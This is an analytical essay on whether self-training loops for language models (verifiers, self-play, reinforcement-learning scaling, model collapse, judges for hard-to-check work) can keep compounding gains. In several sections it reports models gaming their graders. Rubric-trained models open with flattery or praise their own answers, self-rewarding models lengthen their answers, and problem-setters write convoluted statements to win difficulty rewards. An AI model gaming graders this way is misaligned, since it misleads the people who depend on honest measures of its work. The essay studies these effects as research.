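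SWE-smith creates bugs in working programs, either by having a model introduce subtle errors or by applying mechanical changes such as swapping the two branches of a condition. It keeps a bug only if at least one existing test then fails. This illustrates Forethought's argument that posing a hard problem is easier than solving it. Breaking a program takes little skill, even when repairing it takes a lot, and the tests can check a repair regardless of who or what made it.

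Models can also help build the verifier. DeepSeek had thousands of competition programming problems without the official tests, so it used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generated tests. DeepSeek discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest kept those that caught known incorrect solutions. The model did the laborious part, but the quality of the tests still depended on solutions that people had submitted and competition websites had judged.

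People remain heavily involved outside programming. According to Kourabi and Patel, overseas developers build copies of commercial websites, at about $20,000 each, for agents to practice on, and human experts still write most of the rubrics used to grade professional work.

### Copying a stronger model and rewording human text

The term "synthetic data" also covers distillation from a stronger model and having a model rewrite existing text, for example by turning a rambling web page into a textbook passage or a list of questions and answers. Unlike both, a data-generation loop needs neither a stronger model nor new text. The best model in the world, trained on everything people have written, could still attempt a hard problem 64 times and run the tests.

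The practices are harder to separate in real training runs. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data to the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have started with abilities that came indirectly from a competitor. DeepSeek also notes that the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model propose plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. The loop raised the AIME score by 62 points, but it built on text that other people and models had written.

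A model can produce synthetic pretraining text by rewriting human text or by writing new material, such as explanations and exercises on a list of topics. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data crucial for further progress once natural data run out. A clearer rewrite may be easier to learn from, and several differently worded versions may teach a model more than repeated passes over the original. But rewriting can't add a fact that was in neither the original page nor the model that rewrote it.

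New material written by a model could improve training data further, but only if there is a way to check it. A developer can run the code in a programming exercise or work through the arithmetic in a mathematics problem. Most prose has no equivalent test, so the developer has to rely on another model's rating of its quality. Premise 1 is therefore much better supported for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks than for general pretraining text.

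### Where the information comes from

The standard objection to all this is that a closed system can't create information. Its mathematical form is the data processing inequality. Let X be the truth about a task, meaning what makes answers right or wrong, and let Zₜ be the model after round t. The mutual information I(X; Zₜ) measures, in bits, how much the model reveals about X. If the next model learns only from the current model's output, then:

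I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

The next model can't contain more information about the task than the current one, no matter how the developer samples or rearranges the output. In practice it will usually contain less, because a finite sample leaves out some of that information.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that training a model to match its own output distribution does not improve it. The paper adds that a generated change counts as an improvement only by some separate criterion, which has to stay meaningful as the system changes.

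Li and colleagues accept the inequality but show that it doesn't apply to loops with a signal from outside. If S is that signal, the limit becomes:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The new term is the information the signal adds about the task beyond what the model already contains. In the earlier example, the verifier passes 5% of attempts. A pass therefore carries log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, and a failure carries 0.07 bits. The average is 0.29 bits per attempt, so 64 verdicts provide at most about 18 bits. If the model always failed or always succeeded, the verdicts would provide no information, which is why DeepSeek's formula gives an advantage of zero in both cases.

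Most of these loops clearly use information from outside the model. STaR and R1-Zero used human-written answer keys, and the programming loops used human-written tests and the results of running the code. The signal also has to keep coming from outside the model. Li and colleagues had a model judge whether responses met certain standards, then repeatedly trained it on its own past judgments. It grew stricter each time until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses had not changed.

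AlphaGo Zero is a harder case, because the rules of Go are short and determine the result of every game. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules alone and would learn nothing from watching millions of games. By the usual measures of information, AlphaGo Zero therefore learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues consider that conclusion clearly wrong.

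Finzi and colleagues argue that the information in data depends on how much computing the learner can do. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing can extract from data, and show that computation can increase it. For example, a game's rules imply which moves are strong, but a network can't work them out in a single pass. A search of 1,600 simulations works out some of them, and training stores the result in the network so later searches don't have to repeat the work. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, and doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

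The same reasoning explains how a language model can improve even without a verifier. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME question 16 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. The model could already produce the extra right answers, but not on every try. Training on the most common answers could make the model give them on the first try. This would not violate the inequality, which limits how much a model knows about a task, not how reliably it uses that knowledge. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, which could easily happen on a problem the model solves in only 5% of tries.

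Computation can draw out what a set of rules, a proof system or a model's existing knowledge already implies. Questions such as whether a new drug works or how customers will respond to a product can't be answered this way, because the answers aren't implied by anything the system has. Feedback on them has to come from the world, so the loop of generating data and training on it can run only as fast as the results come in.

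## Whether the gains repeat from round to round

A loop that improves a model a lot in its first round may do much less in its second. The gain ratio measures this. It is the improvement from one round divided by the improvement from the round before. If the first round adds g points and the ratio stays at q, the total gain after n rounds is:

total = g × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

When q is below 1, the total gain cannot exceed g / (1 − q). If the first gain is 10 points and the ratio is 0.5, the next gains are 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, and the total approaches 20 points. With a ratio of exactly 1, the formula no longer applies, and the loop adds 10 points every round.

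| Gain ratio | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | none |

Only the last row describes an acceleration. A loop in either of the first two rows may be very useful, but it raises the capability curve by a limited amount and then stops adding to it.

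Rounds can also get shorter. If each round gains 10% less than the last but takes 20% less time, the gain per month rises by an eighth each round. The loop speeds up, but if the first round gains 10 points, all the rounds together still can't add more than 100.

The gain ratio depends on the scale. A test score can't exceed 100%, so its gain ratio must eventually fall below 1 even if the model keeps improving steadily. A falling ratio near the top of a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a loop is running out of gains. The evidence is much stronger if scores stall halfway up the scale or the model gets worse.

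### AlphaGo Zero's learning curve

AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner test of whether gains repeat because its Elo rating has no built-in maximum. In the longest run that Silver and colleagues described, the program trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. After about 3 days, its rating passed that of the AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol (3,739). After about 21 days, it matched that of a later version, AlphaGo Master (4,858). It finished at 5,185.

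Random play has a rating below zero on this scale, so the program gained more than 1,000 points a day at first. It then gained about 60 a day for 18 days and about 17 a day for the last 19. Its total gain over those last 19 days was about 30% of its gain over the previous 18.

The most successful self-training loop on record therefore slowed down sharply, but it still far surpassed the best human players. A gain ratio below 1 doesn't prevent a loop from reaching superhuman ability if the early gains are large enough.

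### Self-play with language models

Researchers have language models set their own problems in mathematics and programming, where there is no opponent to beat, and hope that the problems will get harder as the models improve.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a Python interpreter as the verifier. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The reward for setting a problem is 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, or zero if the model never solves it, so the reward is highest for problems the model solves only occasionally.

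The average score on separate tests of coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no interpreter. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems. Another copy, the Solver, answers each problem ten times, and training treats its most common answer, the label, as correct. The loop keeps only problems where three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of them match.

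Their model with 4 billion parameters improved for three rounds and then got worse:

| Round | Average mathematics score | Gain | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | +5.5 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | +0.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | +0.7 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | −2.6 | 42% |

The first round provided more than 80% of the total gain. The majority-vote labels became less accurate because the Challenger learned to write harder problems. In a separate check of 200 problems from each of the first three rounds, the share of labels that matched GPT-4o's answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%.

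Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started to decline after round 1, when 71% of its labels were right, but the larger model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also makes a model's output less varied. Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Its score peaked after round 1, and by round 3 only a third of its labels were right.

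Other loops that rely on voting have the same problem. In *AERO* (2026), majority votes were right only 35% of the time by the fifth round. A stricter check on answers did better, but its accuracy also fell. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, the labels became more accurate over three rounds even as the loop moved on to harder questions. That loop labeled an existing pool of questions, some of which came with correct answers, instead of writing its own.

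Games avoid the labeling problem because the rules decide who won. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play against themselves at tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game. After 400 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although none of the tests involved these games. Training on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average score only to 39.7%.

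The researchers compared scores before and after training, so the result gives no gain ratio. The result also depended on correcting for the first player's advantage in games such as tic-tac-toe, which the researchers did by comparing each outcome with the average for that game and side. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 steps, and the gains on other tasks disappeared.

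### Self-play for software agents

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to insert bugs into real programs and then repair them. The model had to work out how to run each program's tests, and automatic checks confirmed that the bug made some of them fail. Its score rose by 10.4 points on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model improved steadily throughout training and stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests.

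The run showed no clear stopping point, but related experiments show how such a loop could stall. When the researchers just asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes that taught it little. They got better results by telling it to delete large pieces of code or undo past improvements. Training the model only to repair bugs left over from earlier self-play also worked less well than having it write new ones as it improved.

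To keep the bugs varied, the loop turned the model's failed repairs into new problems. It did this only once per bug, because repeating it was likely to produce bugs that overlapped with existing ones. *SWE-growth* (2026), a later design, adds a separate teacher model that attempts the same repairs, so the student model no longer learns only from itself.

### What happens in longer runs

Most of these experiments were too short to show where the gains end. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods, including STaR, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for 15 rounds each on a model with 4 billion parameters. With every method, the model's performance improved, leveled off and then declined.

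They examined R-Zero most closely, using eight attempts at each of 500 problems:

| Round | Right on a single attempt | At least one of eight right | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

To find out why, they trained a small model to predict the text of each round's problems and answers, and tested it on the next round's. By round 3, the new text was no harder to predict than the old, so the loop had stopped producing anything new. Accuracy peaked one round later. Stopping each of the six methods when its new text became no harder to predict raised their average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%.

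New problems can look different from earlier ones without teaching the model anything new. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways this happens. The problem-setter may return to types of problem it used in earlier rounds, or it may change the wording while testing the same skill. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests bringing in outside material, enlarging the model as the data get richer, and making sure progress in one role helps the others.

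An experiment in *RemoteZero* (2026) supports the first suggestion. The model's accuracy on geography questions rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, when it was close to leveling off. The model kept improving when the pool of questions grew, but the pool doubled at every stage, so this loop needed exponentially more outside data to continue.

Newer models can also level off early. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) describes a 40-round loop with DeepSeek V4 Flash on a question-answering benchmark, in which all the visible improvement came in the first few rounds.

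The strongest evidence that gains can continue comes from formal mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 200 rounds on 3,323 problems written for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. For each unsolved problem, one copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem for another copy to practice on. When the reward depended only on difficulty, the copy writing the problems learned to produce long, convoluted statements. Eventually more than 80% of its conclusions were strings of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% in the original problems. The researchers therefore added a third copy, the Guide, to score each practice problem for relevance and clarity.

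With the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did in four attempts per problem. The small model needed 6.3 million attempts, about 1,900 per target problem.

The gains slowed even here. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved and estimated that it would level off at 67.1%, compared with 65.5% without the Guide and about 60% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The share solved can't exceed 100%, but the fitted curve levels off well below that. The researchers suspect that the Guide would also have to learn for the loop to solve the hardest problems.

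Compounding is possible in theory. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) models mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbors. If the network is well connected and the prover meets certain assumptions about what it learns from training, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially. That is a gain ratio above 1, but only in the number of theorems, so a thousand minor variations on one theorem would count as a thousand. The paper also proposes a measure of diversity, because in practice problem-setters tend to produce artificially complicated theorems.

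None of these experiments shows a gain ratio that stays above 1. They used much smaller models and much less compute than the leading companies have, and in both *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* the larger models kept improving for longer. Frontier models might therefore improve for more rounds before they peak, but that alone would not mean their gains compound.

### Model collapse

The loss of variety in these loops is a mild form of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one instead of the original text. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly poor text.

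A bell curve shows why this happens. Suppose a "model" consists only of an average and a variance, which measures how widely values spread. Each generation draws n samples from the last one and estimates both numbers from them. A small sample usually misses the extremes, so the standard estimate of the variance comes out slightly too low on average:

expected variance after t generations = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

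With 10 samples per generation, 35% of the variance remains after 10 generations and 12% after 20. With 100 samples, 90% remains after 10 generations, but the variance keeps shrinking. At first, a value at least two standard deviations from the average appears about once in 22 draws. When 35% of the variance remains, a value that far from the average appears about once in 1,400.

In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, the model's output replaced the real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added the output to the real data instead and found that the collapse no longer occurred. Their simplest case was fitting a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation's output replaces the data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after the first. If the data accumulate,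 the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third adds a ninth, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error.

A model can avoid collapse without improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on an accumulating mixture of real and generated data can still end up worse than one trained only on the real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains collapse as a gradual loss of information about the real data, which a regular supply of new real data can prevent.

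These experiments mostly trained on unfiltered samples, so they don't apply directly to a loop with a verifier. Filtering can raise quality, but it may also reduce variety faster. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, a perfect verifier keeps the better half, and the next model reproduces the average and spread of what remains. The average rises by 0.8 standard deviations in the first round, but the spread shrinks to 60% of what it was. The next gain is therefore 60% as large, a gain ratio of 0.6, and the total gain can never exceed about two of the original standard deviations.

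The gains in this example shrink even though the verifier never makes a mistake. If new problems or random exploration restored the original spread after every round, the ratio would be 1. This is why so much effort went into varying the problems in the loops that lasted longest.

### How reinforcement learning scales

A developer can also keep one set of problems and spend more compute on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns by testing models every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems held back from training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added newer work, the study used more than 400,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

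R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting rate, C is the compute spent and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 100 units and B is 1:

| Compute | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | – |
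| 10 | 23.6% | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 1,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 10,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

The gain ratio is about 5 from the first tenfold increase to the second, then falls to 1 and then to 0.2. A few rounds of growing gains are therefore weak evidence of lasting acceleration. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that scores should roughly follow this shape under simplified conditions, including training on a single problem.

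The ceiling depends on the model and training method, so developers can raise it by changing either. In Khatri and colleagues' study, a larger model matched a smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and then surpassed it. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling, although progress was slower at first. A company that releases a better base model every year can switch to it before the gains from training the old one level off, but the further gains then depend on whatever improved the base model.

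Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 to estimate how much reinforcement learning compute it takes to raise a model's score. A hundredfold increase took o1 from about 33% to 66% on the AIME mathematics competition. Across both models, Ord found that a 10,000-fold increase took the score from about 26% to 88%. Letting a model reason for 100 times as long gave about the same improvement as 10,000 times as much training. He argued that such increases in training had been feasible only because developers started with very little reinforcement learning, and that further ones would soon be impractical.

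In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord explains part of why reinforcement learning takes so much compute. During pretraining, each token of text can teach the model at most 16 bits early on and a few bits later. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, pretraining on the same amount of text offers tens of thousands of times as much information. This comparison exaggerates the difference in value, since most of what pretraining teaches has nothing to do with the task. But the problem gets worse as agents take on longer tasks, because each verdict then takes more compute.

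Later results fit the S-shaped curve better than they fit the expectation of an imminent slowdown. Bailey and colleagues used the same formula, and their estimated ceiling changed by only 1.6% when they left out the last 30% of the run. Yet time horizons grew from 40 minutes for o1 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, which rules out another 10,000-fold increase as the explanation for their progress. Ord estimated what it takes to push one method further, but developers seem to have sustained progress largely by improving the methods, data and base models.

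### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods only make a model more reliable at things it can already do. If they are right, a loop built on these methods must eventually stop producing gains.

The evidence comes from giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first to 95% but lowers the second to zero. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

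Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. The base models also already produced the kind of reasoning that the trained models used. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation differed because a stronger teacher could add reasoning the student lacked.

A weakness of the test is that lucky guesses count. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem would have a 63% chance of including the right answer. A high score with many attempts therefore doesn't always show that a model can solve the problems.

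Lean proofs provide a cleaner test, because a model is very unlikely to guess a complete proof. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the problems unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of them within 8 million attempts. Part of the difference may come from the extra attempts, but self-play made progress on these problems from the start.

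The practice problems are a plausible explanation. A model learns nothing useful from a problem it always fails, but it can learn from an easier one and then try the original again. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training on a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore apply more to training on a fixed set of problems than to reinforcement learning in general.

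The line between a new ability and a more reliable one is also blurry. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking, training never makes a correct answer possible that was impossible before. But an answer that would turn up once in a billion attempts is out of reach in practice, so training that makes it common adds something useful.

Greater reliability can also let a model do longer tasks. If a task fails at the first mistake, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time, from about 69 steps at a 1% error rate to about 138 at 0.5%. A loop that only improved reliability could lengthen time horizons for many rounds, as long as it kept halving the error rate. It would not help with tasks that include a step the model never gets right.

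## Tasks whose results are hard to check

The self-training loops that worked best all had an accurate check that was easy to run, such as a proof checker, a test suite or the rules of a game. Most paid work has no such check. Premise 3 is that the gains reach this work anyway, either because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over or because models become good enough judges to replace the check.

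### From proofs to long projects

| Kind of task | What checks the result | Typical wait | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker such as Lean | Seconds to hours | The formal statement may not match the intended theorem |
| Code with tests | Running the tests | Seconds to minutes | Tests cover only part of what makes code good |
| Forecast | The event itself | Days to years | Luck affects every single result |
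| Research judgement | Other researchers' opinions, or how the project turns out | Hours for opinions, months or years for results | Experts disagree |
| Long project, such as building a company | What eventually happens | Years | Nobody can rerun it with one decision changed |

Passing tests doesn't guarantee that code is ready to use. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was ready to merge, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. A training loop that rewarded passing the tests would still have counted the code that passed as a success.

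A forecast eventually gets a definite answer, but one answer is little evidence of the forecaster's skill. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 80% has an expected score of 0.22. That difference is so small compared with the effect of luck that it takes more than 300 questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

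Research judgement is hard to check because even experts disagree on the right answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals. The researchers initially agreed on only 53% of the comparisons. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the study excluded every judgement made without strong confidence.

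Long projects are even harder to turn into training data. A company that launches a product gets one result, perhaps years later, and can't make 64 attempts and keep the three that worked.

### The solved mathematical problems of 2026

Mathematics has the best checks on results, and it also had the most dramatic progress in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

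Many of the new results came with computer-checked proofs. In October, OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them fully solve an open problem, another 27% solve special cases, and 42% come with a complete proof in Lean. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (机器之心, 2026) puts the share with a Lean version at about 60%, possibly because it includes partial Lean versions.

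The proof checker seems to have played little part in finding these proofs. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an OpenAI statement about ten earlier results, released in the summer. According to that statement, the model translated the arguments into formal proofs only after people had written them up with its help. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI also attributes almost all of the 372 results to a single agent working from a single prompt. That leaves little room for a large outer loop of proposing proofs and checking them.

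Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples are usually easier to check than general proofs, so this also counts against the idea that ease of checking the finished result drove the wave.

Being able to check results probably mattered more during training, when reinforcement learning can reward correct answers to a vast number of problems. We can't tell from the solved problems how much this contributed, and mathematics has other advantages. It requires no laboratory or customers, because the axioms already imply the answers. Attempts are also cheap enough that OpenAI could pose about 4,000 problems and publish the 9% on which the model made progress. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

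Theoretical physics has no routine equivalent of Lean, but models do very well there too. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from a test of 50 unpublished research-level problems, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at under $3 per problem. These problems have definite answers, so the result widens the range of mathematics-like work in which models excel, but it isn't evidence about the tasks in the lower rows of the table.

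### Judging research

TASTE tests models only on comparisons that its researchers judged with strong confidence. The final version has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the scores within each pair differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Most others were near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models at agentic work.

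With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so TASTE can't rank the models or detect slow improvement. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals address the same question, models may give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

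A model can also agree with experts and still be wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead scored research judgement by results. On eight AI research tasks, a model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score.

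This efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks for their quick, clear feedback. Models can evidently make good research decisions when an experiment gives the answer within hours, but TASTE is about which projects are worth starting, which no experiment of that length can settle.

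*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with the papers each field published in 2026. The agents fell well short of matching the human research communities. They had less trouble finding the directions researchers pursued than arriving at the same concrete approaches. But a different approach isn't necessarily worse, and it will take years to find out which of the unused proposals were good.

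### Visual perception

Models can also be unreliable at tasks whose results are easy to check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions with known answers, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they had only an 86% chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly on each of four tries. Even with a small error rate, the chance of at least one mistake grows over 16 answers, as it does over the steps of a long task.

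Errors in visual perception, mostly miscounting objects or misjudging positions and directions, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, likewise attributes 53% of failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so their benchmark exaggerates how often models make such mistakes, but it still shows what kinds of mistakes they make.

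Extra reasoning barely helps with visual questions. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its reliability score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 points on visual ones. Many self-training loops turn the results of longer reasoning into training data, so a model would learn little about images from them. Repeated sampling has limits too. Until GPT-6 Astra was added to *HumanSightBench* (2026), another visual test, all eight models tested had failed the same 16% of questions on all three tries. For those questions, a loop would have had no correct answers to select.

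### Substitutes for a verifier

A developer can have a model grade work that can't be checked mechanically. However, any judge makes errors, and picking the highest-scoring answers also picks the ones the judge overrates. Mild selection mostly finds better answers, but as selection gets stronger, the judge's errors account for more of the apparent improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the verdicts of one large judge model as true quality and trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then picked whichever of n answers a small judge liked best and looked up its true quality, which followed this formula:

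true quality = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how strong the selection is, α how well the small judge tracks quality at first, and β how fast its errors take over. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

| Answers to choose from | Strength of selection (d) | True quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
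| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

The small judge's own score keeps rising all the way down the table. A larger judge raises the peak but doesn't remove it.

Developers try to make the judge more accurate by giving it a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reports that training a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 rubric-graded examples improved its results on open-ended tests by 5.2%. During training, though, the model learned to earn points without improving the content, by opening with praise for the user's question or describing how good its own answer was. The researchers had to add a rubric that penalized this. Larger models may still have the habit. One commentator's impression is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But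 Its Head Gets Dumb*).

A stricter judge can make different mistakes. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it rejected 56% of the weak proposals but also a quarter of the sound ones. If half of all proposals were sound, 51% of those accepted with the first prompt would be sound, compared with 63% with the second.

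A model can also grade its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 2 70B to prefer the answers it had rated highest. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where another model compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, but its answers also grew from about 1,100 characters to about 2,600. Dubois and colleagues later found that GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate on that test was 22.9% when it was told to be brief and 64.3% when it was told to be wordy, so some of Llama's gain probably came from writing longer answers. Self-grading can also drift. When Li and colleagues trained a model on its own verdicts, it ended up rejecting nearly everything.

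Real outcomes are harder to game than a model's judgment, but they arrive slowly and depend heavily on luck. Turtel and colleagues, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 forecasting questions, most of them machine-written. An average of seven of its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.193, about the same as OpenAI's o1 and better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. The reward depended only on the final probability, not on the reasoning, and the researchers had to penalize gibberish and missing explanations to keep training stable. They could train on so many questions only because the answers were already available, whereas a model learning from its predictions about next year would have to wait a year for the results.

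### Whether training on mathematics and code improves other work

These substitutes would be unnecessary if training on checkable tasks made models better at everything else. The earlier experiment was encouraging because playing tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation games improved a small model's scores on unrelated reasoning tests.

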